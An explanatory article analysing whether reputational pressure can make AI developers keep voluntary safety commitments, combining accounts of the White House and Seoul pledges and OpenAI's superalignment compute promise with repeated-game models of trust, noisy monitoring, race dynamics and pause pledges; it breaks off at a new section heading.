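# Reputational incentives for AI developers to keep voluntary safety commitments

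## Safety pledges and the idea of reputation as enforcement

A voluntary safety commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by an AI developer about safety conduct that no law required at the time. Since 2023, many of the companies that train the most capable AI models have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect model weights (the files that hold a trained model) from theft, publish what they find and, in some cases, hold a model back. Most of these promises have no legal force. A common view is that companies would keep them anyway to protect their reputations, because people who matter to a company would notice a breach and treat it less favorably afterwards. Economists have modeled this idea formally since the early 1980s, mostly for shops and manufacturers, and their models give fairly exact conditions for when it works.

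### Three forms of pledge

Some pledges are joint statements to governments. An early one is the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a list of eight promises from July 2023. Signatories commit to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and to publishing a report on every significant new model they release. Other promises are looser, such as those to "work toward information sharing" and "prioritize research on societal risks". Outsiders can check whether a company published a report, but they can hardly check how far it prioritized a line of research. Promises about particular models cover only those more powerful than the company's most advanced model at that time.

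The document contains no penalty for a signatory that breaks its promises, no inspector and no procedure for complaints. The companies "intend" the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Any consequences for breaking them have to come from general law on deceptive claims or from damage to the company's reputation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored 16 companies on the eight promises, closes with a call for clearer wording and public verification. A further White House accord followed in September 2026.

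On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of joint promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). More organizations had joined by February 2025. The commitments go further than the White House list. According to the text archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

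The Seoul text also lets companies change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish the change and give reasons. A company that finds a threshold inconvenient can therefore rewrite it openly and stay within the terms, and people may well disagree about whether the revision counts as a broken promise. Companies may also withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm to them from disclosing it would be out of proportion to the public benefit. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge but added that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

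The thresholds belong in a safety framework, a published company policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023, Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and Google DeepMind has its Frontier Safety Framework. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes their shared structure as an if-then commitment, in which a developer whose model reaches a stated capability applies a stated safeguard or stops. Its example is a model that could coach a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would release such a model only in a form from which a determined user could not extract the advice, and would store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to reach them. A developer unable to do both would neither deploy nor store the model until it could.

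An if-then commitment is a pause pledge when its consequence is to stop training or to withhold a model. The frameworks in force in September 2024 differed on this point. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards rated "medium" or lower, and would develop it further only if the rating was "high" or lower. Anthropic committed to pause as needed, in a policy it has since changed. Google DeepMind would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", which left it an alternative to pausing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting among the policies' shared features, along with provisions for updating the policies.

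Writers disagree about whether competition strengthens or weakens these frameworks. Karnofsky saw the potential for a "race to the top" in which developers start to compete on safeguards because they can release powerful models only with strong ones. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper that rates several AI governance arrangements, argues instead that rivals can undercut a developer that spends on safety, and that once one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. The paper rates voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design in its sample because companies revise them unilaterally and nobody outside enforces them. Much of this disagreement is about whether anyone with influence over a developer rewards it for being safer than its rivals.

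### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Companies also make promises about single issues, and the best documented of these concerns computing power, or compute. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the following four years.

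OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and the company told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was moving them to other work. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, based on accounts from half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share. They said the team got its compute through an ordinary budget that the company reassessed each quarter, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

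It is less clear that this was a breach than the headline suggests. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had specified how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Read literally, the promise runs until July 2027, so a shortfall in May 2024 did not yet violate it. In the original announcement, OpenAI also said that it expected many teams to contribute, although it tied the compute to aligning superintelligent systems and called the new team its chief bet.

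In July 2024, members of the US Senate wrote to OpenAI asking how it would deliver the 20 percent or, failing that, what share it was giving to safety research. The Indian news outlet NDTV reported that the company stood by the promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then described the pledge as covering compute for "safety efforts across the entire company". That category is much wider than the one in the announcement, and almost any laboratory could fill part of it with work it would have done anyway. Kahn's sources make a strong case that the company starved the team of compute. They could say much less about OpenAI's total spending on safety, which no outsider could audit.

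### A game of keep or skip

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that whoever made it will follow through. A small game shows why a developer has trouble earning that belief with words. The developer has made a pledge and chooses whether to keep it. An audience, which could be customers, investors, employees or a regulator, must choose whether to trust the developer before knowing whether the developer has kept the pledge.

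Suppose trust is worth 3 units to the developer in each round. This trust premium would in practice consist of extra sales, easier hiring, cheaper capital or lighter regulation. Keeping the pledge reduces the developer's payoff by 1 unit. The audience gains 1 if it trusts a developer that keeps its pledge, loses 1 if it trusts one that skips its pledge, and gets nothing if it withholds trust. Each cell below gives the developer's payoff and then the audience's.

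| | Audience trusts | Audience withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Developer skips | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, if the audience trusts the developer, the developer gets 3 by skipping and 2 by keeping the pledge. If the audience withholds trust, the developer gets 0 by skipping and loses 1 by keeping it. Skipping is better for the developer in both cases. The audience can work this out too, so it withholds trust, and both sides end with 0. Both would have done better if the developer had kept the pledge and the audience had trusted it. A more solemn pledge would not help, because it would not change the payoffs in the table.

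### How repetition can help

Now suppose the same developer plays repeatedly with no known end, and the audience trusts it until its first breach and never again. Breaking the pledge today earns the developer 3 and then nothing, while keeping it earns 2 in every round. The choice depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that the developer puts on the next round relative to this one. Keeping the pledge forever is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ), which is at least 3 whenever δ is at least one third.

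A smaller trust premium gives the developer less reason to keep its pledge. If trust were worth 1.25 a round instead of 3, keeping the pledge would be worthwhile only for a developer with a discount factor of at least 0.8. Klein and Leffler (1981) analyzed this mechanism for ordinary trade in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They showed that repeat purchases can enforce a contract when buyers pay a price high enough that the seller has something to lose by cheating.

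This arrangement collapses if everyone knows which round is the last. In that round the developer has no future to protect, so it breaks its pledge, and the audience withholds trust. Because that outcome is already settled, good conduct in the round before cannot affect it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The game theorist Reinhard Selten described this problem using the example of a chain store that faces a series of potential competitors. Endless repetition makes trust possible but does not guarantee it. If the audience never trusts and the developer never keeps a pledge, neither can gain by changing course alone, so this bad outcome is also stable.

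The analysis changes if the audience is unsure what type of developer it faces. The developer might be a commitment type, which would keep its pledge under any circumstances, or an opportunistic type, which keeps its pledge only when doing so is in its interest. An opportunistic developer now has a motive to imitate the commitment type, since a single breach would reveal that it is opportunistic. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, proved that even a very small doubt is enough to make reputation matter in Selten's game, where a store fights early competitors at a loss to deter later ones. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, defined a player's reputation as the beliefs others hold about its unknown characteristics, and found that reputation is more valuable when more rounds remain and when the discount factor is higher.

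The numbers in Kreps and Wilson's own example also apply to the table above. The example assumes that the audience initially sees a one-in-ten chance that the developer is a commitment type, and that the developer weighs all rounds equally. With five or more rounds to go, an opportunistic developer keeps every pledge. It keeps its pledge with probability 7/9 with four rounds to go, 3/7 with three and 1/3 with two, and it never does in the final round. In the early rounds the audience's belief stays at one in ten, because both types keep their pledges and a kept pledge is therefore no evidence of the developer's type. An audience that cares only about conduct still gets what it wants until the last few rounds. But a long clean record does not show that a developer would keep its word if the stakes or the time horizon changed.

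*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) proves a general version of the idea. In its model, a long-run player takes part in every round and cares about later ones, while each opponent plays only once but can see all earlier play. Suppose the opponents give some chance, however small, to the long-run player being a type that always follows one particular strategy, the one the long-run player would most like to bind itself to. Then in every equilibrium of the game, a patient enough long-run player gets nearly the payoff it would get if it were bound to that strategy. In the table that payoff is 2, from a pledge kept and trusted. Because the result holds in every equilibrium, it rules out the outcome in which the audience never trusts the developer's pledge and the developer never keeps it.

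The opponents in this result are short-run players. They act on their current beliefs about the long-run player and have no strategic interest in later rounds. Customers with many alternatives and small shareholders come close to fitting this description.

Fudenberg and Levine had to modify their result for games in which the players do not move at the same time, because in those games two different strategies can look the same to an observer. Pause pledges are especially prone to this problem. Until a model reaches the stated capability, a developer that would stop acts exactly like one that would carry on, so observers can watch for years and have no record on which to judge the most important promise. Promises to publish a report with each release are easier to judge, since each release shows whether the developer kept them.

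### Four tests for an audience

In these models, reputation disciplines a developer only if an audience sees some signal of whether the developer kept its pledge, cares whether it did, can withdraw something the developer values, and acts on its current belief instead of bargaining over the future. Customers, investors, employees and regulators can each fail to meet a different one of these conditions.

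OpenAI's compute promise most strained the requirement that outsiders see a public signal, meaning imperfect evidence of compliance such as a leak, an incident or a system card (the report that a developer publishes about a new model). Compute budgets are internal. People on the team could see what they were receiving, but the public learned of it only after the team's leaders had resigned, and from sources who, Kahn explained, stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Because there was no agreed way to count the 20 percent, even a full set of accounts might not have settled whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

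An audience can see a breach clearly and still not mind. In the table, the audience loses 1 when it trusts a developer that skips. For a customer who wants only the most capable model at a given price, that loss becomes a gain of 1, so trusting is the better choice whatever the developer does. The developer then skips and earns 3 every round. Such a customer would punish a broken pledge only if it affected something the customer was paying for, such as the security of its own data.

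Disapproval must also harm the developer. If the trust premium from an audience is zero, the developer gets 0 for skipping a commitment and −1 for keeping it, whatever that audience thinks. Researchers and campaigners who follow safety pledges closely may often be such an audience, because they buy little and hold few shares. They can still matter indirectly, by supplying the signal that an employee or a large customer acts on. The reputational penalty is the total loss from audiences' changed beliefs about the developer, excluding any fines or damages.

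The requirement that an audience act on its current beliefs is less intuitive. A short-run player withholds trust after a breach because it now expects another one. It is not trying to punish the developer, so it has no threat that it might later prefer not to carry out. A party with a long future of its own, such as a government or a major business partner, may forgive a breach to preserve the relationship or use it to extract a concession. It can still punish the developer, sometimes severely, but Fudenberg and Levine's result no longer guarantees that the developer will benefit from a good reputation. The outcome then depends largely on what the two sides want from each other next.

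The British government's conduct in the spring of 2024 fits this pattern. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. The following month, when the government was announcing new promises in Seoul, Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether voluntary commitments were enough given the missing access. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". This is weak evidence of a breach, since the access may only have been delayed. It is better evidence that ministers, as an audience for the pledges, had little reason to press the companies about the first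 agreement while seeking their signatures on a second.

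## The formal condition for keeping a costly pledge when evidence is noisy

In the keep-or-skip game, the audience learned of every breach. In practice, a breach may never come to light, and a developer that kept all its promises may still suffer a leak or an accident that looks like carelessness. Economists call this imperfect monitoring. It lowers the cost a developer will bear to protect its reputation, and a short calculation shows by how much.

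### Deriving the condition

Suppose that in each round trust is worth v to the developer and keeping the pledge costs c. At the end of the round, the audience sees a good or a bad public signal. A bad signal appears with probability p if the developer broke the pledge and with a lower probability q if the developer kept it, so the detection gap is p − q. The first bad signal ends trust permanently.

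Take a trusted developer that always keeps its pledge, and let V be the present value of everything it expects to earn. It earns v − c in this round. With probability 1 − q the signal is good, and the developer then enters the next round in the same position as before. Weighting that next round by the discount factor δ gives

V = (v − c) + δ(1 − q)V, and therefore V = (v − c) / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

Now let the developer skip the pledge once and then go back to keeping it. It saves c immediately, but its chance of losing trust rises from q to p, which costs it δ(p − q)V on average. Keeping the pledge pays if

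δ(p − q)V ≥ c.

Checking a single breach is enough, because if any longer pattern of breaches were profitable, some single breach would be profitable too. V itself depends on c, since a developer with an expensive pledge earns less from being trusted and has less to lose. Substituting for V and collecting the terms in c gives

c ≤ vδ(p − q) / (1 − δ(1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the highest cost that reputation can support. When the audience sees everything (p = 1 and q = 0), it simplifies to vδ. With a trust premium of 3 and a cost of 1, the developer then needs a discount factor of at least one third, as in the simpler game.

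In the table, v is 10. In the last column, the discount factor approaches 1, which represents a developer that cares about the distant future as much as the present.

| Bad signal after breach (p) | Bad signal after compliance (q) | Detection gap | Highest cost at δ = 0.9 | Highest cost as δ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
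| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

Suppose a pledge costs 4 and false alarms occur 10 percent of the time. Being trusted is then worth about 31.6. If a breach produces a bad signal 30 percent of the time, the developer's expected loss of future trust from skipping the pledge is 5.7, which is more than 4, so it keeps the pledge. If a breach produces a bad signal only 20 percent of the time, the expected loss is 2.8, so it skips. The developer's values and the size of its trust premium are the same in both cases.

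As δ approaches 1, the limit rises only to v(1 − q/p), so the ratio of false alarms to true ones sets a ceiling that more patience cannot raise. The same ceiling appears in an example from *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004), where a firm chooses between high and low effort and customers see only a noisy sign of quality. In terms of the pledge game, trust is worth 2 and effort costs 1, so customers can reward effort only if a bad sign is more than twice as likely after low effort as after high effort.

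Below the ceiling, greater patience can make up for rarer evidence. Suppose bad signals become ten times rarer, with probability 0.03 after a breach and 0.01 after compliance. At a discount factor of 0.9, the highest supportable cost falls from 4.9 to 1.4, but raising the discount factor to 0.99 brings it back to 5.0. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a general limit on incentives that combines discounting with the precision of monitoring, for a much wider class of games. A developer's incentive to keep its pledge depends on how much it discounts the future over the time that evidence of a breach usually takes to surface.

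### Why false alarms weaken the incentive

Three rows of the table have the same detection gap of 0.1, but the highest supportable cost ranges from 2.4 to 4.7, mostly because of false alarms. At q = 0.1, a developer that never breaks its pledge loses the audience's trust after ten rounds on average, and has a 65 percent chance of losing it within ten rounds. If the pledge costs 3, being trusted is worth 70 to an honest developer that faces no false alarms, but only 36.8 to one that faces them at this rate. False alarms are unfair to the honest developer, and they also reduce what any developer stands to lose by cheating.

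An audience can therefore do better by ignoring weak evidence. Suppose there are two kinds of bad signal. Leaked internal documents appear 20 percent of the time after a breach and 1 percent of the time after compliance, while unfavorable press coverage without documents appears 10 percent and 9 percent of the time, respectively. If the audience reacts to both, p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, and the highest supportable cost is 4.9. If it reacts only to documents, it catches fewer breaches, but the highest supportable cost rises to 6.1, and an honest developer keeps the audience's trust for an average of 100 rounds instead of ten.

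### Shorter punishments and slower reviews

Permanent loss of trust is a harsh response to evidence that may be false. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analyzed a milder response in a model of a cartel. Its members agree to restrict output but cannot see how much the others produce, so a low market price could mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. When the price is low, the members compete normally for a while and then return to restricting output. In equilibrium nobody cheats, but weak demand still triggers these periods of competition, which are needed to deter cheating.

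An AI developer's audience could likewise withhold trust for a fixed number of rounds and then resume. With v = 10, δ = 0.9, p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the threat of a permanent loss of trust can sustain a pledge that costs up to 4.9. The limit falls to 4.2 for a ten-round loss, 3.5 for five rounds and 1.4 for one. If the pledge costs 3, four rounds are enough, and the value of being an honest, trusted developer is 53.5, compared with 36.8 when the loss is permanent. A pledge that costs 4.5 needs at least 14 rounds. A short loss of trust therefore suits low-cost pledges, while expensive ones, which include most promises to delay or withhold a model, need a long one.

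Real evidence varies in strength, which complicates the case for leniency. In a 1992 passage that the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes, the economist David Pearce compares punishing a wide range of bad outcomes mildly with punishing a narrow range severely. Punishing the wide range generally works worse because it distinguishes good conduct from bad less well. The same reasoning applies to the example of leaked documents and press coverage. If an audience has to be lenient because so many of its alarms are false, it may do better to raise its standard of evidence first.

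Timing also affects cooperation. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares a lower interest rate, more frequent decisions and faster reporting of results. The three changes have the same effect if everyone sees everything. With noisy evidence, a lower interest rate makes cooperation easier, but more frequent decisions and faster reporting make it harder when the interest rate is already low.

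Slower reporting can help because it lets the audience judge several signals together. Suppose the audience reviews the record every two rounds and ends trust only if both signals were bad. An honest developer then fails a review 1 percent of the time. If its pledge costs 1, being trusted is worth 86.3, compared with 47.4 when a single bad signal ends trust. But a developer that breaks one promise fails only 3 percent of the time, so the arrangement deters breaches only if the pledge costs no more than about 1.3. The developer also must not see the first signal before deciding whether to keep its second promise, because if it knew the first was good, it could break the second without risking a failed review. An outside auditor could meet this requirement by keeping interim findings confidential, whereas a stream of press reports would reveal each signal as it arrived.

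### What a kept pledge reveals

In all these calculations, the audience stops trusting the developer after a bad signal because everyone expects breaches to follow, and the developer, with no trust left to protect, then breaches. The audience learns nothing about the developer from the signal, because if the incentive works, the developer kept its pledge and the audience can infer that the alarm was false. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) distinguishes this approach from one in which the audience learns about the developer's type from its record. The learning approach is closer to what most people mean by "reputation".

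A record of keeping easy pledges should raise an audience's confidence in a developer only slowly. Suppose the audience starts with even odds between a commitment type, which always keeps its pledges, and an opportunistic type, which keeps easy ones 95 percent of the time because it gains little by breaking them. An opportunist keeps five in a row with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. By Bayes' rule, the audience's belief in the commitment type after five kept pledges is 1/(1 + 0.77), or about 56 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take 43 kept pledges.

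The audience can learn more from a single costly pledge than from all of these. If an opportunist would keep it only 20 percent of the time, seeing the developer keep it raises the audience's confidence that the developer is not an opportunist from 50 to 83 percent.

Noise slows the learning further. If the audience sees only signals, with p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, a commitment type produces a good signal 90 percent of the time, and an opportunist that keeps 95 percent of its pledges produces one 89 percent of the time. Starting from a belief of 50 percent, five good signals raise the audience's belief to just over 51 percent, while a single bad signal lowers it to 48. An audience that reasons this way will hardly react to one bad story, so the sudden and lasting loss of trust that the formal condition assumes needs either much clearer evidence or some coordination among the people who would withdraw.

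Even so, customers' learning can give a patient developer a higher payoff than punishment alone. Mailath and Samuelson explain that whenever customers expect low effort, high effort surprises them and raises their belief that the firm is a commitment type. They cannot be surprised indefinitely, so if the firm persists, they eventually come to expect high effort. Fudenberg and Levine extended their theorem to noisy signals in 1992. In the example in Cripps and colleagues, a patient enough firm can count on a payoff close to 2, while punishment alone could give it at most 1.5 at the signal rates used here.

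The benefit does not last if the firm's type is fixed. Cripps and colleagues proved that, under imperfect monitoring, customers almost surely learn the firm's true type eventually if the reputation is for conduct that the firm would not choose in a single round. As customers' beliefs settle, each new signal changes them less, so a small lapse does the firm almost no harm. The firm then lapses more often, and customers learn its type from the accumulated signals. A lasting reputation requires something that renews customers' uncertainty about the firm's type. At an AI company, a change of chief executive or controlling investors could do this, though it could equally replace a committed leadership with an opportunistic one.

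### When the audience misreads the evidence

*The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) shows how much the learning result depends on the audience knowing what good conduct looks like. In the paper, customers believe that a committed firm would produce good signals slightly more often than is possible. A firm that always does its best therefore falls short of what they expect, and they attribute its good results to an ordinary firm in favorable conditions. However small the misperception, a sufficiently patient firm loses all the extra value that uncertainty about its type had created, though it can still earn what punishment alone would support.

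A comparable audience for AI might expect a company that took safety seriously to have no incidents, and attribute a merely good record to luck or to models that were not yet dangerous. Vong's theorem applies in the limit as the firm becomes extremely patient, so it does not predict how quickly a real reputation would erode. Vong also proves that reputation survives a mistaken view of the evidence as long as some version of the commitment story still fits what people observe. A developer could therefore gain from telling its audience in advance how many problems to expect from careful work.

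In other cases, people do not know whether a signal is good or bad. *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring* (Deb and Ishii, 2025) studies audiences that are unsure how signals relate to conduct, and finds equilibria in which the long-run player does much worse than it would if it could bind itself. For example, a system card that lists many dangerous behaviors may come from a developer that tested thoroughly or from one that built a hazardous model, and a reader who cannot tell which has no reason to reward the disclosure.

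### Vague wording

The detection gap depends partly on how a developer words its promise. Suppose a clear pledge to run a named test before release has p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, and the developer replaces it with a promise to test "thoroughly". When evidence of skipped tests comes out, the developer can now interpret the promise in a way that makes its conduct compliant, and the audience accepts this a third of the time. That lowers p to 0.2, halves the detection gap and cuts the highest supportable cost from 4.9 to 3.2.

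If the audience also excused a third of the false alarms, the limit would fall only to 4.3. But vague wording can also increase false alarms, because critics who read the promise strictly will accuse a developer that kept a reasonable version of it. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.15, the limit is 1.6. If breach and compliance produce bad signals equally often, the limit is zero, no matter how valuable the audience's trust is.

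A vague pledge is also easier to keep, so a developer may build a perfect record by keeping promises that never required it to do anything it disliked.

Precise promises have their own drawback, which economists have studied in monetary policy. *The Advantage of Transparency in Monetary Policy Instruments* (Kehoe and Atkeson, 2006) separates how tightly a policy instrument is linked to inflation from how easily the public can monitor it. A tight link is always desirable, and easy monitoring is valuable when the government cannot bind itself to a policy. An earlier version of the argument, *The Advantage of Transparent Instruments of Monetary Policy* (Atkeson and Kehoe, 2001), found that it is easier to give a government incentives for good policy when it targets the exchange rate, which anybody can look up, than when it targets money supply growth.

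Safety pledges involve a similar choice. A promise to keep the risk of catastrophe below some level is closely tied to what people care about, but it is harder to check than a promise to publish the results of a particular test, which is only loosely tied to safety. Where reputation is the only enforcement, the promise to publish is more likely to change what a developer does, although it also gives the developer an incentive to satisfy the test and neglect everything else.

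Audiences might punish vagueness itself. Geraats's *Transparency and Reputation* models central banks that choose whether to publish their forecasts. Publication exposes weak banks, but markets can react badly enough to secrecy that banks publish without a legal duty to do so. For AI developers to face the same pressure, an audience would have to treat an evasive promise as bad news when the developer makes it, before any breach.

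### Promises that depend on private test results

An if-then commitment creates a further problem because it ties an action to circumstances that outsiders may not see. They see whether a developer released a model, but they may not see what its internal tests found. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) studies reputations of this kind. In one of its examples, a country wants to deter attacks by fighting back whenever it detects one. If potential attackers see only that it fought half the time, they cannot tell whether it was responding to attacks or fighting at random, which would not deter them.

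Luo and Wolitzky found that the reputation can still work if the promised rule is also the most profitable way for the long-run player to produce the same visible pattern. For example, a developer might have two new models, one dangerous and one harmless, and release only one of them. If the dangerous model would earn 8 and the harmless one 3, withholding the harmless model is the more profitable way to appear restrained. An audience that understands this has no reason to find the restraint reassuring. But if releasing the dangerous model would also bring 6 in expected losses from accidents and lawsuits, that model would be worth only 2 on balance. The developer would then rather withhold the dangerous model, and the audience can infer this.

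Pause pledges are therefore weakest where the most dangerous models are also the most profitable and the developer bears little of the harm they cause. In the deterrence example, when the committed action is less attractive in the circumstances that call for it than in others, and the audience thinks a commitment type unlikely, the long-run player gets close to its worst possible payoff however patient it is. Giving the audience access to the test results would remove the ambiguity, because the standard theorems apply when the audience can see both the circumstances and the action, though it would still have to trust that the tests were sound.

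### Which assumptions fail for AI developers

The calculations assume many similar rounds. If each round is a major model release and a developer has two a year, keeping the 43 pledges needed to raise an audience's belief to 90 percent would take more than 21 years. Some commitments come due far less often, and a pause pledge might bind only once. A foreseeable last round or a sudden rise in the cost of compliance would weaken the incentive further.

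They also assume that the audience knows roughly how tempting a breach is. In Pei's *Trust and betrayals*, by contrast, a patient player always gains something from betraying those who trust it, and only the player knows how much. No type of player is committed to good conduct. The player can still benefit from being trusted, but even in its best equilibrium it earns less than it would if it could bind itself. To get close to its best equilibrium payoff, it has to vary its conduct with its record instead of following the same rule in every round. A player that behaves well for a while may therefore still be planning to betray later.

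Safety frameworks also change, while the simple model repeats one pledge forever. A reputation can survive such changes. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) models a player that makes a new promise in each round, after learning its current costs. The audience sees the latest promise and whether the player kept its earlier ones. A patient player can do about as well as if it could bind itself, provided it usually knows what it will be able to deliver. The paper's example of a promise gone wrong is Lincoln Electric, which in 1992 promised its workers a share of domestic profits and then lost the money in foreign operations it had recently bought. The result also holds if the audience's information about broken promises contains some errors.

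In that model, every promise ends up either kept or broken. An AI developer can instead withdraw a promise before it comes due, which leaves no broken promise on its record. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) studies players who can add or remove signals from their own records. A player who can delete an entry is never worse off for having it, so the entry cannot serve as a punishment. Public archives prevent a developer from erasing an old pledge, but if readers never count a withdrawal as a breach, the developer can avoid the reputational penalty by revising its framework before the pledge comes due.

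Irreversible harm is the most serious departure from the model. The condition for keeping a pledge includes the developer's cost and its future trust premium, but not the damage a breach does to other people. The developer can lose at most V from a damaged reputation. In the example with v = 10, a cost of 3 and no false alarms, V is 70, whether the breach delays a report or contributes to a disaster. Audiences may react more strongly to a disaster, which would raise p for the breaches that lead to one, but the developer still cannot lose more than V.

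A disaster might also end the relationship in which the developer would have been penalized for its breach. Luo (2025), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studied games in which the players' actions affect the chance that play stops for good. In these games, reputation can be worthless even to an extremely patient player whose actions are all visible, because the game may end before good conduct brings any benefit. Luo shows that reputation becomes valuable again if the game is likely enough to continue for good conduct to be worthwhile, and if the audience's response depends only on its current beliefs about the player. The first condition may fail for a developer that expects a rival or its own next model to end the contest soon.

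## Models of races, short horizons and promises that depend on rivals

A developer's incentive to keep a pledge depends on its cost of compliance, its trust premium and its discount factor, and a race can worsen all three. Compliance may suddenly cost far more than it used to. The trust premium may shrink because a developer that slows down may lose customers who still believe its promises. The discount factor may fall because a rival may end the contest before the developer benefits from a good reputation.

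### The chance that the contest ends

Let h be the chance in each round that the contest ends or that past reputation stops mattering. If the developer would otherwise weight the next round at 0.95, its discount factor becomes

δ = 0.95(1 − h).

The table applies this to the earlier example, where trust is worth 10 a round and a bad signal appears 30 percent of the time after a breach and 10 percent after compliance.

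| Chance of ending per round (h) | Average number of rounds | Discount factor (δ) | Highest supportable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.90 | 4.9 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.86 | 4.3 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.67 | 2.5 |
| about 0.47 | 2.1 | 0.50 | 1.5 |

Suppose a developer releases two major models a year. If it thinks there is an even chance that the contest will end within three years, h is about 0.11 and reputation can support a cost of up to 4.2. If it thinks there is an even chance that the contest will end within one year, h is about 0.29 and the limit falls to 2.5.

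A developer has a high h if it expects either itself or a rival to take a decisive lead soon. If it wins, it may no longer need its customers' trust, and if a rival wins, it may have no trust premium left to protect. Because h depends on the developer's own estimate, a mistaken belief that the contest is nearly over weakens the incentive as much as a correct one.

AI development may have no such endpoint. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) called the case for an endpoint speculative and described an alternative, a perpetual race in which companies try to stay ahead of each other. A perpetual race would keep h low, although companies would still have reason to hurry while the gaps between them were small. They also warned that being first is not always an advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

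The unraveling argument from the chain-store game depends on a last round that everyone can identify. No AI developer has one, but a round that is merely likely to be the last can have the same effect. Suppose breaking a pledge saves the developer 3, and h is 0.05 in every round except one, when everyone expects a 90 percent chance that the contest will end. After that round, being trusted is worth 37.3, but a breach during it loses the developer only 0.7 in expected future trust, so it breaks the pledge. The audience expects this and withholds trust for that round, so a good reputation at the start of the round is worth just 3.5. A breach one round earlier therefore loses the developer only 0.6, so it would break its pledge then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. As in Kreps and Wilson's example, some doubt about the developer's type could delay the collapse until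 shortly before the critical round.

### A sudden rise in the cost of a pledge

The cost of keeping a pledge may be low for years and then rise sharply. For a developer with an ordinary cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, with the other numbers unchanged, being trusted is worth 47.4. If the cost jumps for a single round, the developer will keep the pledge only if that round's cost is no more than δ(p − q)V, or about 8.5, which is less than one round's trust premium.

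A pause pledge is likely to follow this pattern. It costs almost nothing until a model reaches the stated capability, and then it may cost all the revenue from that model. A developer can therefore keep the pledge for years and drop it the first time it requires a pause, without any change in its values or its patience. If the same jump comes when h is 0.3, the limit is only 3.0.

If a breach were certain to produce a bad signal, the developer would accept a much higher one-off cost to keep its promise, up to 38.4. A breach of a pause pledge can go unnoticed if test results are private, so an independent evaluator with access to them could matter most in the round when keeping the pledge becomes expensive.

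The calculation also assumes that a developer returns to the same market position after a pause, which may not happen in a race. Suppose that pausing costs nothing immediately but lets a rival take some of the developer's customers for good. The developer then does better by breaking the pledge if pausing would permanently reduce its trust premium from 10 to less than 8. A better reputation cannot make up for this loss, because the customers leave for a more capable model rather than out of distrust.

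### When conduct changes the chance of survival

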